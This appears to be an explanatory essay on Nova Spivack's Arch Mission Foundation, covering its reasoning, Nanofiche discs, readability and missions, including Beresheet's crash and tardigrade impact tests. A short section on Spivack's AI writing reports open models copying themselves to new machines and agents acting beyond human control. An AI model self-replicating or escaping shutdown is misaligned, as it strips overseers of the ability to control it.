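# Nova Spivack's Arch Mission Foundation and the long-term preservation of human knowledge

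## Why Spivack wants a backup of civilization

The Arch Mission Foundation is a US non-profit that makes durable archives of human knowledge and places them on Earth, in orbit and on the Moon, hoping that a record will outlast the civilization that wrote it. It calls each archive an Arch Library ("Arch" is short for archive, and staff pronounce it "ark"). Its plan to spread many Arch Libraries over Earth and the solar system is called the Billion Year Archive. The plan includes the Lunar Library, a series of archives for the Moon. The first of these flew on the Israeli lander Beresheet in 2019.

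The idea came from Nova Spivack, an internet entrepreneur who co-founded EarthWeb in 1994 and saw it go public in 1998. His later company, Radar Networks, built Twine, one of the first consumer products of the semantic web, an effort to label online information so that software can use its meaning. In *Biography*, Spivack also recalls that a job in his youth at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines brought him into contact with Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, and Brewster Kahle, who later founded the Internet Archive. Both became advisers to the foundation.

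Spivack published the proposal on his blog in September 2015. Nick Slavin joined him as co-founder, and they officially launched the Arch Mission Foundation on 24 October 2016. In *The Lunar Library*, an overview of the Moon project, Spivack (2019) lists only himself and Slavin as founders and says Matthew Hoerl joined soon afterwards, but the foundation's current website also lists Hoerl as a co-founder.

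The 2019 overview also traces the idea to a childhood dream and to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scholars compile an encyclopedia to shorten the dark age after a galactic empire falls. The dream seems to have been literal. In a blog post, Spivack describes dreaming in the winter of 1978, when he was eight, that the world turned cold, the air became toxic and governments moved a chosen few into sealed cities under the permafrost. Years later, a few hundred of them walked out, lived in caves and started again. Spivack leaves open how to interpret the dream. In both the dream and the novels, people survive a collapse and have to rebuild, whereas the 2015 proposal starts from extinction.

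### The 2015 proposal

In *Let's Put the Wikipedia in Space*, Spivack described the archives as a "planetary insurance policy" against an "extinction-level event". He listed comet and meteor impacts, thermonuclear war, a sudden volcanic greenhouse, a global pandemic, biological warfare, grey goo (a hypothetical swarm of self-copying nanomachines that consumes everything in reach), giant solar flares, bursts of high-energy particles from the galaxy, large electromagnetic pulses, and robots or AI that "terminate the humans". He introduced the list casually, with "take your pick", and put AI last without discussing it. He considered such events "extremely unlikely but not impossible".

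That made low cost important. Spivack estimated that the first archive could fly within 24 months for less than $1 million, thought that a few hundred thousand dollars might buy room on somebody else's launch, and considered raising the money on Kickstarter. Though he did not write out the reasoning, such insurance is worth buying if p × q × B is greater than C, where p is the chance of the catastrophe, q the chance that somebody afterwards finds, reads and uses the archive, B the good it does them and C the cost. Even if p is tiny, the archive can be worth building if B is enormous and C is small, but q can be tiny as well. To raise q, Spivack wanted to put the first archive in a known orbit where it would be easy to find. He put off until after 2050 the devices that would signal to finders and teach them. The insurance metaphor is also odd, because an ordinary policy pays the people who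 bought it or their heirs, while after an extinction any benefit would go to somebody else.

The plan ran in three phases:

- **2016 to 2050.** The first device, Arch 1, would carry the whole English Wikipedia on a commercial satellite in geostationary orbit, ideally with updates from the ground. Later versions might add other languages, the genomes of many species and sections that sponsors paid to fill. Copies would go into other orbits and into safe places on Earth. Arch 2 would hold more and transmit its contents to receivers on the ground.
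- **2050 to 2100.** Arch 3 would have a dead man's switch: if nobody answered its periodic signal, it would start calling Earth by radio, and once someone replied it would send its contents in an endless loop. A more advanced version would teach a civilization with radio how to build a better receiver and computer. Arch 4 would extend the network to Mars and other planets.
- **2100 and beyond.** Arch 5 would be smaller and more autonomous, and would copy and power itself with materials from space. As a "stretch goal" Spivack imagined writing the archive into the genome of a hardy bacterium and releasing it on new planets, which, he granted, "does raise ethical questions".

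Almost everything on this list is a working machine. The archives the foundation has built are passive objects because, as Spivack conceded in the 2019 overview, nobody knows how to design electronics that will run on the Moon "even for decades", let alone for thousands of years. He asked any reader with a solution to come forward. A dead man's switch that has to wait out the fall of a civilization needs electronics that last that long. The overview lists remote updates as a goal for a later generation of Arch Libraries. Until then, the foundation has to send a new disc whenever it wants to add to the collection.

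### From an insurance policy to an obligation

Spivack's view of the odds changed too. In Scientific American's *DNA-Coded “Lunar Library” Aims to Preserve Civilization for Millennia*, an interview from before the first Moon flight, he kept the insurance metaphor but justified it by the history of civilizations, saying "most of them don't make it, statistically". He then moved straight to solar flares and impacts. The inference is loose because people generally survived the fall of past civilizations, often under new rulers, so the historical record is decent evidence that collapse is common but poor evidence about extinction.

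By 2019 Spivack was citing Stephen Hawking, among others, for the view that unless humanity soon colonizes the solar system, it will probably destroy itself or be destroyed by nature within a hundred years, or thousands at most. He added that a backup on Earth "might be needed sooner than we expect". He gives no probability estimate of his own to support this shift from "extremely unlikely".

The Arch Mission Foundation now makes the case much more briefly on its website, and this version is probably the strongest. The foundation argues that modern civilization has no backup. If a global catastrophe happened today, most collective knowledge would be gone within a decade, and rebuilding it would take centuries. People alive today therefore have a moral obligation to their ancestors and descendants to make archives that would shorten the rebuilding.

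Spivack supplies some of the missing steps elsewhere. Solid-state drives and optical discs last only decades, he told Scientific American, and the hardware that reads them is also short-lived. Microfiche, the film many institutions use for miniature copies of documents, needs controlled temperature and humidity, and most state archives certify it for only 25 to 50 years. A society that lost its power grid and chip factories could not run its data centres or copy old files onto new drives. The most persuasive part of the argument is that modern records need constant upkeep, which clay tablets never did.

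The foundation offers no study, model or historical case to support its figures of a decade and of centuries. The decade is hard to reconcile with Spivack's own figures, because a drive that lasts for decades still holds its data after ten years, and microfiche can last for up to 800 years in ideal conditions. Printed books also need no electricity. The claim would be easier to defend if "gone" meant "out of reach", since files are useless when nobody can power a computer to read them, but the foundation does not draw that distinction. "No backup" is also an exaggeration. In the 2019 overview, Spivack acknowledges older preservation projects as partners, including the Memory of Mankind archive and the Long Now Foundation's Rosetta disk, a miniature record of the world's languages.

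The obligation combines a debt to descendants with a separate debt to ancestors. An archive can benefit descendants only if there are some. If the living owe their ancestors anything, it is presumably to preserve what those ancestors made, and that duty could hold even if no humans remained to benefit. Spivack appeals to something like this when he writes of passing on the legacy of the billions who have lived to "whomever come after us". The website bases the duty more narrowly on shortening the time that rebuilding takes, so a sceptic can accept the duty in full and still doubt that nickel discs fulfil it.

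### Survivors or successors?

A civilizational collapse here means the loss of most of a society's institutions, technology and knowledge while some of its people survive. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, so a collapse counts as one only if humanity never recovers. A well-known definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" where others would write "humanity". That wording leaves unclear whether human extinction would count if another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, since Earth-originating intelligence would then have continued after a gap.

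Spivack takes this case seriously, imagining in the 2019 overview that primitive hominids evolve again 500 million years from now, long after our species has gone, and that one of them picks up an Arch Library. Twenty pages later, Spivack describes "a global nuclear war or an extinction-level event" that shuts civilization down "for years, decades or even centuries", after which the archives help to regenerate it. Regeneration that soon would require survivors, so the description only makes sense for a collapse that falls short of extinction. The 2015 post has the same ambiguity, since Spivack promises there that a policy against extinction will benefit "future generations on Earth".

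One archive could not serve survivors of a nuclear war and a species that evolves in the distant future equally well. The survivors would want help within months or years, somewhere they could walk to. They would probably still read a language spoken today, and they would need to know about clean water and seed long before they needed art history. The future species could wait, but it would share no language with us and would need an object that had lasted for geological ages. The Moon is a sensible place for that object, but an archive there would be useless to the survivors.

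The foundation's website appeals to the need to rebuild, but its choices mostly favour readers in the distant future, and much of the engineering is for archaeologists who may not be human. Spivack defines the audience as "human like" beings with at least the microscopes of the 1600s, chiefly scientists, archaeologists and historians, "or those in need of the knowledge of the past". The archives on Earth are largely for distant readers too. The overview describes a search for caves, underwater sites and deep vaults that are inaccessible today but that someone might rediscover in a million years or more. However, the Spivack biography mentions a deposit inside a mountain bunker in Switzerland, which survivors might conceivably reach.

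The Arch Mission Foundation makes its boldest promise on its *The Billion Year Archive* page, which describes the project as the first practical one with the potential to "guarantee that our species and civilization will never be lost". This again blurs the difference between a species and a record of it. Spivack made a more modest but still confident claim to Scientific American, saying that with enough copies in enough places, the data will be there in several billion years "if there's anybody to find it".

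### If nobody ever finds one

Spivack accepts that perhaps no one will ever find the backup. He writes in the 2019 overview that the distant benefits "may not occur at all" and that "if they do, we won't know about it". In the 2015 post, he had already promised an educational project and a storage network for the solar system. In 2019 he went further and suggested that the benefits to people now alive might be at least as important as the long-term ones.

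Some of the project's benefits are technical. The foundation promotes new storage media: Nanofiche (thin nickel sheets etched with microscopic pages or digital data), quartz glass written by laser, and synthetic DNA. Spivack has compared the foundation to a privately funded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By 2019 it had two spin-off companies, one of which, NanoArchival, supplies its Nanofiche. But governments and companies have their own reasons to want durable storage, and it is hard to know how much of the research would have happened without the foundation.

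He also thinks the technology could hold a future interplanetary society together. He expects colonies on different planets to produce more data than radio links could carry, so that their shared information, and then their cultures, would drift apart. He proposes shipping the data physically, using robotic stations that catch small payloads and throw them onward. Each colony would also keep a local copy in case war or disaster cut the link. Spivack gives the one-way delay to Mars as 8 to 48 minutes, roughly double the true figure (light takes about 3 to 22 minutes), but his argument depends more on bandwidth than on delay, and a shipment of storage can deliver more data than a radio link. It is less clear that the shipments would need Arch technology, since Mars rovers have worked for years with flash memory.

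The cultural claims are larger and harder to test. Spivack likens the Billion Year Archive to the pyramids and the Gothic cathedrals, which drew whole societies into a single long project and forced their builders to invent. He wants to give every child on Earth a personal space in the archive, so that they could look up at the Moon and feel part of a spacefaring civilization. Above all, he hopes for a "knowledge civilization", one that turns from basic survival to advancing knowledge and becomes "more collectively intelligent" as a result. He does not explain how a set of discs would bring this about. In a post in Spivack's *Category Archives*, a list of technology articles on his site, he says he has been writing about collective intelligence, or "group minds", for almost 30 years.

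The Arch Mission Foundation's current website devotes less space to these hopes than the overview did. It leads with catastrophe and rebuilding, and lists teaching the public about "existential threats to modern civilization" among the foundation's aims. The foundation takes a lighter tone on the front page, where it promises a real-life *Encyclopedia Galactica* and invites visitors to "archive your name forever".

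### Spivack on AI since 2025

Spivack has since come to write mostly about the last item on the 2015 list. Nearly all the 2025 and 2026 posts in his technology list are about AI, while the list's most recent post about the archives is a November 2023 announcement of the second Lunar Library.

In early 2026, in *The Quiet Part Out Loud*, Spivack called autonomous AI agents an existential cyber threat. He argued that agents can already operate computers on their own and pay for computing power with cryptocurrency, and that researchers have shown open models copying themselves to new machines. He warned that someone who combined these abilities maliciously could release something nobody could switch off. He called for defensive agents to hunt hostile ones, reliable ways to tell agents from people online, international cooperation like that needed for pandemics, and a red line at self-replication.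 He did not propose a backup of civilization, and the article mentions the foundation only in the closing biographical note.

Spivack is building advanced AI as well as warning about it. In February 2026, he announced a system called Magenta-1 in *I Have Built a Working AGI*. He considers it an artificial general intelligence because it out-thinks him in his own fields and improves itself. As safeguards, he approves every change it proposes to its own code and keeps it from acting on the world.

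Spivack doesn't use AI as an argument for the archive in either post, and it would be an awkward one. An AI that crippled the world's computers might leave billions of people needing a record they could read without one. But the AI in the 2015 list, the kind that "terminates the humans", would leave nobody to use the archive, and the AI itself would probably already have the knowledge in Wikipedia.

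## How the Lunar Library works and whether a finder could read it

The disc that flew in 2019 is a stack of 25 nickel sheets, 120 mm across and about as thick as a DVD. The top four sheets are the analog layers, whose pages are tiny pictures that anyone with a good enough microscope can read. The 21 below are the digital layers, which hold data in DVD format and need a reading device and software. Spivack counts about 60,000 pages on the analog layers and 30 million in the whole library, so a finder would need a computer to read all but about one page in 500.

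### Growing a library in nickel

NanoArchival makes Nanofiche much as record factories make their stampers. Software turns the pages into a pattern of fine ridges, and a laser etches the pattern into a glass plate at 300,000 dots per inch, or one dot every 85 nanometres. An electric current then deposits nickel on the glass atom by atom. The finished foil peels off with raised letters and can serve as a mould for more copies.

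Each sheet is 40 microns (0.04 mm) thick and weighs 4 grams, so the stack is 1 mm thick and weighs 100 grams. These figures are consistent, since a nickel disc of that size should weigh almost exactly 4 grams. The flight copy was slightly lighter because the builders cut away the centre.

Shortly before shipping, the team added a thin film of epoxy resin between the layers to strengthen the stack, which may have made it harder to read. Only the top face of each sheet carries data, so a finder has to separate the sheets to read anything below the cover, and Spivack warns that the nickel bends and scratches easily. Epoxy is a carbon-based plastic, a kind of material he expects to decay, so the sheets might eventually come loose on their own. Anyone who arrived before then would need the right solvent and would have to handle the sheets gently.

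The figure of 30 million pages is plausible on a rough check. Twenty-one ordinary DVDs hold 99 gigabytes, in line with the 100 that Spivack gives, and the files expand to about 200 gigabytes. That is about 6.7 kilobytes a page, enough for a full page of text with some formatting code. This is a rough estimate, though, because the library also holds images, audio, video and software, and because page counts vary widely. Spivack puts the English Wikipedia at 7.5 million printed pages, whereas Vice's *Inside the Plan to Print All of Wikipedia* reported 25 million in 2018.

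At that time Spivack still planned to etch all of Wikipedia as readable pictures, on hundreds of layers. At the 2019 disc's density of 20,000 pages per sheet, even 7.5 million pages would fill 375 sheets weighing 1.5 kilograms. The disc that flew has 12,000 pages of selected Wikipedia articles as pictures and stores the full text in its digital layers.

### The "staircase of knowledge"

Spivack calls the reading order a "staircase of knowledge", in which each level should teach a finder enough to reach the next. The first level requires only the naked eye. The cover sheet is shiny, with holographic shapes, visible lettering and page-shaped rectangles, all meant to prompt a finder to look closer. The sheet also holds 1,500 pages, readable at 100x magnification, including the first part of the Primer and instructions for accessing the digital layers.

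The next three sheets hold 20,000 pages each, and Spivack gives conflicting figures in the overview for the magnification needed to read them. In one place he says that 150 to 200 is enough for all four analog layers, but his list of the sheets' contents gives 1,000 for the second, third and fourth. Vice also reported 1,000 for the earlier design. The difference matters because the foundation's stated minimum is a finder with the microscopes of the 1600s. Spivack points out that Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria at a magnification of 270. But letters on the denser sheets are only one micron tall, about the size of a bacterium, and telling an "e" from a "c" is harder than seeing a speck. A finder would probably need the optics of the late 1800s to read these sheets, so only the cover sheet clearly meets the foundation's standard.

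Spivack had told Scientific American that the foundation would supply a microscope, "of course", but he lists none in the 2019 payload.

A finder with a strong enough lens can read the extended Primer on the third sheet. It explains about a million concepts by pairing pictures and diagrams with words in many languages, with English as the language of reference. The team built it from visual dictionaries, illustrated encyclopedias and textbooks. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, added the 1,000 pages of its wearable Rosetta disk, which contains the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in many languages. In the Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library*, Spivack calls the Rosetta material a "very important codex" without which the archive might make no sense to a future reader. The same article says the analog layers hold "more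 than 20,000" pages, a third of Spivack's own figure.

The next step is by far the hardest. The analog layers include ECMA-267, the technical standard for DVDs, which the finder would have to use to image the microscopic pits along each disc's track, turn them into bits, undo the standard's coding, correct the errors and reassemble the files. The finder could read the pits with a laser as the disc spins or photograph them through a microscope, but either method requires a computer. Humans took more than 300 years to get from Leeuwenhoek's microscope to the DVD. The analog pages on computers and semiconductors might shorten that time considerably for a finder, but they would still have to build the industry that the pages describe.

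The finder would next need to understand the file formats. The foundation supplies specifications and source code for decompressing and opening the files, and Spivack says it wrote the essential ones in formats the analog layers teach. The digital layers also hold three copies, each in a different format, of PanLex, a database of 25 million words in 5,700 languages. The last step is to read the main collection, which includes a text-only copy of the English Wikipedia as of 20 July 2018 and tens of thousands of books.

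Outsiders cannot judge how well the Primer teaches. Its sources are under copyright, and Spivack says the foundation cannot show what it looks like for at least 50 years. He describes no trial in which people who knew none of its languages tried to learn from it.

### What to send

When choosing the library's contents, Spivack wanted to avoid the kind of criticism the Pioneer plaques received. These two engraved plates left Earth on NASA probes in 1972 and 1973 with a message for extraterrestrials. The designers drew a naked man and woman to represent all of humanity. They included the man's genitals but left out the woman's, and critics complained that both figures looked mainly white. Spivack concluded that any attempt to reduce humanity to a few generic examples will go wrong, so he chose to "err on the side of over-sharing". The foundation gathers large collections that others have already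 compiled, such as Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright books. Spivack calls this approach "curate the curators".

In *Showing Off to the Universe* (2018), Wolfram reaches a similar view for a different reason. He argues that mathematical truths reveal nothing about us because anyone can derive them, while the arbitrary details of human history exist nowhere else. He would send an encyclopedia or, with enough room, the whole web.

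The analog layers have room for only about 0.2% of the pages, so somebody had to choose them. Besides the Primer, the cover sheet carries the websites of the foundation and of SpaceIL, the Israeli organization that built the lander. It also has an Israeli time capsule with the Hebrew Bible and children's drawings, and essays about the future by 100 "visionaries". The fourth sheet includes the secrets behind the illusions of the magician David Copperfield, who is on the foundation's advisory board. A finder who had a microscope but couldn't read the digital layers would get a picture of humanity at least as peculiar as the one Pioneer carried.

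### Nickel against glass and DNA

Before nickel, the foundation used 5D storage, a technique that Peter Kazansky developed at the University of Southampton, in which a laser writes tiny structures inside quartz glass. The five dimensions are each structure's three coordinates and two optical properties. In theory, a six-inch disc holds 360 terabytes for at least 14 billion years. But Spivack told Vice that writing was so slow and expensive that he stored only Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy in the first archive. No machine could read the data back automatically either. In 2019 he expected both problems to last another ten years.

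In February 2026 Allison, Anderson and colleagues described Silica, a Microsoft system that writes, stores and reads data in glass, in *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*. A plate 120 mm square and 2 mm thick holds 4.8 terabytes, enough for 24 uncompressed copies of the Lunar Library. Each laser beam writes 25.6 megabits a second, so one beam could write the whole library in about 17 hours. Ageing tests on borosilicate, a cheaper glass, suggest that data will last more than 10,000 years. A month later Project Silica (2026) put the capacity of a borosilicate plate at 2 terabytes and said its writers and readers were simpler and cheaper. HotHardware's *SPhotonix Touts 5D Glass Storage To Preserve Data For Billions Of Years* gives early estimates of $6,000 for a reader and $30,000 for a writer that use Kazansky's own technique.

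DNA has disappointed by comparison. Digital data can be encoded in the molecule's four chemical letters, and the attraction is density. Spivack told Scientific American that a droplet could contain Amazon's entire data centre. In 2019 he wrote that within 12 months the foundation would be able to put the whole Lunar Library, some 200 gigabytes, into a small tube of DNA. Artdaily's *Library to add cutting-edge molecular data storage device* (2026) described a single gigabyte, in a vial that the Library of Congress prepared for a national time capsule, as "trailblazing". Thomas Heinis of Imperial College London said in Live Science's *This new DNA storage system can fit 10 billion songs* that the main obstacle is the cost of making the DNA. Catalog, which Spivack listed in 2019 among the groups working with the foundation on DNA, has gone bust.

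DNA is also the most fragile of the three. Spivack told Scientific American that scientists had found dinosaur-age DNA in amber, but nobody has managed to reproduce those results from the 1990s. The oldest reliably recovered DNA is roughly two million years old. Spivack concedes in the overview that heat and radiation make DNA a poor choice for space.

Claims about nickel's durability should also be discounted somewhat. Spivack says it can last for billions of years in space if protected. Momméja (2024), in *Time, bits, and nickel*, cites an estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 years for the Long Now Foundation's nickel disk. That estimate is for Earth, and a metal sheet should last longer without air or water, but Spivack's figure is extrapolated from nickel's chemistry. His range for the 2019 disc starts at 50 million years and depends mostly on meteorites.

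The slowness of writing to 5D glass is no longer much of a reason to prefer nickel. Spivack's other reason is better. A finder could start reading nickel with a lens, but without a computer they could do nothing with a vial of DNA or with 5D glass, which Spivack regards as a purely digital medium.

### Would a finder see a message?

Wolfram became an adviser to the foundation only after telling Spivack that the project was "a bit futile". He doubts that any object can prove that it was made on purpose. As a boy he picked up an odd little object on a beach in Sicily. An archaeology museum told him it was natural, and a natural history museum told him it was man-made. Wind can make hexagons in sand, and a vast hexagonal storm surrounds Saturn's north pole, though Immanuel Kant thought that a regular hexagon in the sand must have a rational cause.

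Making the pattern more elaborate would not help, because finders could still attribute even a very intricate design to nature. Wolfram argues in his Principle of Computational Equivalence that, past a low threshold, all systems perform equally sophisticated computations, whether they are brains, computers or the weather.

He also argues that meaning depends on shared context, which is lost over time. At Caral, a site in Peru more than 4,000 years old, he kept asking his guide what the structures were for, and the answer was almost always "it was for ceremonial purposes". When he wrote, scholars still had not deciphered Linear A or the Indus script, though humans created both within the last 5,000 years.

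Martin Kunze, who founded the Memory of Mankind archive of ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine, answers him in the overview. Kunze argues that a species needs fire and metal to build an industry, and therefore dry land and oxygen. To get from splitting stones to building spacecraft, it must also be curious, understand cause and effect, share what it learns and keep records. He concludes that whoever can reach a lander on the Moon will know what a record is and will want to examine this one. He says we would go to great lengths to decode a time capsule from intelligent dinosaurs, though they are not our ancestors. He also ventures that "even advanced AI will be interested in its past", because cause and effect implies time.

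Kunze generalizes from the only technical species anyone has seen, but his argument about recognition is stronger than Wolfram's. Most of Wolfram's puzzles involve stones, earthworks and patterns that nature also makes. No known natural process makes a nickel disc covered in thousands of rectangles of repeating symbols, or leaves one among the parts of a spacecraft. Spivack grants that finders could recognize the disc as artificial and still find it dull. The remark about AI is weaker, since a machine can understand that every event has a cause without caring about any particular one. Its interests would depend on how its makers had built it.

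Wolfram's objection still holds for meaning. The scholars who study Linear A have curiosity, writing and human brains, but they have not deciphered it. However, they lack what the Primer offers, which is a huge amount of text with pictures and the same passages in many languages. The Primer also shows each concept in many different images, partly for readers with machine learning. Wolfram suggests a very similar method, such as showing lots of chairs instead of defining "chair". He expects it to work decently for common nouns and less well for verbs and complex constructions. He adds that old pictures have stayed fairly comprehensible, probably because human eyes have not changed. Human readers therefore have the best chance of understanding the Primer, and the chance falls the less a finder resembles us.

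### Dust, beacons and many copies

A finder would first have to locate the disc. Spivack says lunar dust settles at 0.04 inches, about 1 mm, per 1,000 years. At that rate, a disc 1 mm thick lying flat would be under 1 mm of dust after 1,000 years and about 1 metre after a million. (A footnote in the overview says "1016 meters", which is too large by a factor of 1,000.) The rate cannot continue for billions of years, because most of the dust is old soil that impacts kick up and drop again, but a metre is enough to hide a disc from anyone looking for it by eye.

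Spivack has considered several ways to mark the spot. Poles and flags would collect little dust. A strong magnet might show up in a survey, although the planned landing area, Mare Serenitatis, already has a large magnetic anomaly. Mirrors could flash in the sun, perhaps tilted by metal parts that expand in the heat. A reflector in orbit around the Moon would eventually come down, because by his account no lunar orbit is stable. An active beacon would attract the most attention, but it would need the same long-lived electronics as the dead man's switch. None of these designs has been shown to last anywhere near a million years.

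Spivack's main strategy is "many copies, many places". He wants so many Arch Libraries around the solar system that, if anyone is ever there, "there is almost no way they won't find them". Some will go to secret places "that even we plan to forget", so that no single finder can hoard or destroy the whole set. This protects the copies from vandals but makes them harder to find. Wolfram notes that people have already forgotten most of the 10,000 or so time capsules of the twentieth century, while inscriptions in plain sight have done much better.

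Some invented numbers show how far copying can go. Let f be the chance that a finder comes across any one copy intact, n the number of copies, and u the chance that the finder can understand them. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is:

u × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

If f is 1%, the chance that somebody finds at least one of 100 copies intact is 63%. That figure is optimistic, because copies of one design share its weaknesses and are likely to fail together. If u is only 10%, the total falls to about 6%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 10%, because every copy relies on the same Primer and a reader who cannot follow one copy cannot follow the others. The formula also assumes that a finder exists.

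On these numbers, doubling the number of copies to 200 raises the overall chance of success from about 6% to 9%, while doubling the chance of understanding raises it to 13%. Making the library easier to understand doesn't require a launch, and the foundation could begin by giving the Primer to people who read none of its languages and seeing how far they get.

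## What has been delivered and what survived

Between 2018 and 2024, the Arch Mission Foundation sent archives into space on five spacecraft and placed two more archives underground on Earth. One of the five spacecraft burned up in the atmosphere and another hit the Moon at high speed. Nobody has inspected the other three since launch, so an archive's arrival doesn't show that it is intact.

| Archive | Date | Outcome | Condition |
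|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov trilogy in Elon Musk's Tesla | February 2018 | In orbit around the Sun | Not inspected |
| Wikipedia on a SpaceChain satellite | 2018 | Reached low Earth orbit | Unknown |
| First Lunar Library, on Beresheet | April 2019 | Crashed on the Moon | Unknown |
| Lava Library, Hawaii | February 2021 | In a lava tube | Open to inspection |
| Second Lunar Library, on Peregrine | January 2024 | Burned up over the Pacific | Destroyed |
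| Galactic Legacy Archive, on Odysseus | February 2024 | On the Moon, in a lander that tipped over | Probably intact |
| Global Knowledge Vault, Switzerland | 2024 | In an underground research facility | Open to inspection |

### The Tesla's orbit

On 6 February 2018 SpaceX launched its first Falcon Heavy with Musk's Tesla Roadster as a dummy payload. The glove compartment held the first Arch Library, the quartz disc with Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy. The car now circles the Sun on a path that crosses Mars's orbit.

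Spivack wrote in the 2019 overview that it would stay there for about 30 million years. The Arch Mission Foundation says "at least 30 million years" on its Billion Year Archive page, but only "millions of years" on its front page, a claim that is much easier to defend.

The 30-million-year figure does not fit the simulations published a few weeks after the launch in *The random walk of cars and their collision probabilities with planets* (Rein, Tamayo and Vokrouhlický, 2018). The car passes close to Earth about once every 30 years, and a typical pass changes its orbit by a few per cent. Tiny differences in its path grow quickly as a result, and nobody can predict its position more than a few centuries ahead. The researchers therefore simulated 240 versions of the orbit over 15 million years, with starting velocities that differed by about one part in a million. The car hit Earth in about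 22% of them, hit Venus in 12% and fell into the Sun in 12%.

Rein and colleagues conclude that the car has a half-life of about 15 million years. If that half-life held, the car would have a 25% chance of still being in orbit after 30 million years. The true chance may be slightly higher, because collisions with the planets become rarer as the orbit stretches and tilts. The foundation describes 30 million years as the minimum, but the car has only roughly a one-in-four chance of lasting that long. The most likely single ending is a collision with Earth, which the disc would probably not survive.

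The car's unpredictable orbit also undercuts Spivack's 2015 plan to put the first archive where it would be easy to find. After a few hundred years, someone with the car's original coordinates would still have to search much of the inner solar system for it.

The second archive was a copy of the English Wikipedia in solid-state storage, on a small satellite that the company SpaceChain put into low Earth orbit. The Arch Mission Foundation's *Our Missions* gives the launch date as October 2018, while other accounts give February. This archive is probably the least durable, because solid-state drives last only decades by Spivack's figures, and the upper atmosphere gradually drags small satellites down.

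### How Beresheet crashed

Beresheet was the first big test of the Lunar Library. It launched on 21 February 2019 and entered lunar orbit on 4 April. According to Mental Floss' *A Lunar Crash May Have Left Behind a Library of Human Civilization*, a fault made the main engine shut down and restart during the landing attempt on 11 April, and the lander came in too fast. Within a week, SpaceIL said that a command from its controllers had started the chain of events that stopped the engine.

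Reports of the impact speed differ by a factor of seven. Davis (2019) quotes an estimate, based on the last telemetry, that the 150 kg lander hit at 950 metres per second and left a crater 3 to 5 metres wide. A press report reproduced by HobbySpace gives 300 miles per hour, or 134 metres per second. Both could be right if the lower figure is only the vertical speed. A craft moving sideways at 950 metres per second and falling at 134 would hit the ground at about 8 degrees, and the estimate in Davis also refers to a low impact angle.

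Within days the foundation announced that the library might have survived. Its advisers studied images of the crash site from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter and concluded that the impact had probably thrown the disc clear of the lander. Spivack argued that the crash was not hot enough to melt nickel. Smithsonian Magazine quoted him as saying that the payload "may be the only surviving thing from that mission".

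The argument about heat is sound. At 950 metres per second, each kilogram of the disc carried about 450 kilojoules of kinetic energy. Even if all of it had become heat in the disc, the nickel would have warmed by roughly 900 °C, too little to reach its melting point of 1,455 °C. In practice, most of the energy would have gone into crushing the lander and digging the crater.

Even if the disc did not melt, it could have been ruined, because its thin sheets bend and scratch easily. The epoxy between the layers should have helped by binding the 25 sheets into a stiffer block, but epoxy chars at a few hundred degrees and could have failed where the nickel did not. The orbiter's images cannot show whether the disc survived, because the camera resolves objects about half a metre across and the disc is 12 centimetres wide.

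A torn digital sheet would also be much harder to use than a torn analog one. Each analog fragment would still have whole pages on it, but a DVD's data runs along a single spiral track, and a reader needs large parts of it in order.

Nobody has recovered the disc or seen it since the crash. In April 2019, Spivack seemed to allow that it might not have survived when he said the foundation had installed either the first library on the Moon or "the first archaeological ruins" of an attempt to build one. The foundation's mission list now describes the disc as "believed to be intact", but this is the foundation's own belief.

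### Hair, blood and tardigrades

The public learned that the disc had also carried biological samples four months after the crash, when Wired reported on 5 August 2019 that the foundation had added human DNA and thousands of tardigrades a few weeks before launch. Live Science's *Thousands of Tardigrades Stranded on the Moon After Lunar Lander Crash* gives the same sequence of events. Tardigrades, or water bears, are animals up to about a millimetre long that can dry out, curl into a ball called a tun and nearly stop their metabolism. Some have revived after ten years or more.

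The team also used the epoxy between the nickel sheets to hold hair and blood from 24 people, some of the tardigrades, and fragments from holy sites, including a sample from the Bodhi tree in India. They scattered thousands more tardigrades on the sticky tape that held the disc in place. IFLScience also lists plant cells and microorganisms.

Spivack calls this method Artificial Amber, after the tree resin that has preserved insects for millions of years. In the overview he revised eleven days after the crash, he says the initiative "explores the use of synthetic resin" to preserve tissue and DNA. He hopes someone in the far future could extract the DNA and perhaps clone the organisms.

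Spivack's statements about whether the tardigrades survived are hard to reconcile. Yeager's *Tardigrades May Have Made it to the Moon* quotes him telling the BBC that their chances were "extremely high". But BGR's *Crashed Israeli Lunar Lander Left A Bunch Of Microscopic 'Water Bears'* (2019) reports that he tweeted on 6 August that cells were unlikely to survive on the Moon "without a lot more protection from radiation". He may have meant that the animals probably lived through the crash and would die later, though he also told the news agency AFP that they "should be revivable in the future".

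Łukasz Kaczmarek, a tardigrade specialist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, was as confident as Spivack that tardigrades could survive the crash. He told the Guardian that they survive pressures like those of an asteroid strike, so "a small crash like this is nothing to them". But at the time, nobody had measured how well they survive a sudden shock. Earlier experiments had applied steady pressure of up to 7.5 gigapascals (GPa), about 75,000 times atmospheric pressure. In bacteria, steady pressure and shocks of the same size have quite different effects.

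### Shooting tardigrades at sand

Traspas and Burchell (2021) supplied the missing measurement of impact survival in *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts*. They put two or three tardigrades at a time into a water-filled hole in a nylon projectile and froze it for 48 hours to make the animals dormant. They then fired the projectile from a gas gun into sand in a vacuum chamber, poured the sand into water to recover the animals, and watched for movement. As a control, they froze and thawed 20 tardigrades without firing them, and all were moving within nine hours.

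The six shots ranged from 556 to 1,000 metres per second, with peak pressures from 0.61 to 1.31 GPa. All the animals survived at speeds up to 728 metres per second (0.86 GPa). At 901 metres per second (1.14 GPa) none did, and the researchers found only fragments. Survivors took much longer to recover than the control animals, and Traspas and Burchell do not know whether the survivors could still reproduce. The exact threshold is uncertain because there were so few animals per shot, but the result clearly contradicts the idea that tardigrades can easily survive an asteroid strike, which typically produces tens of gigapascals.

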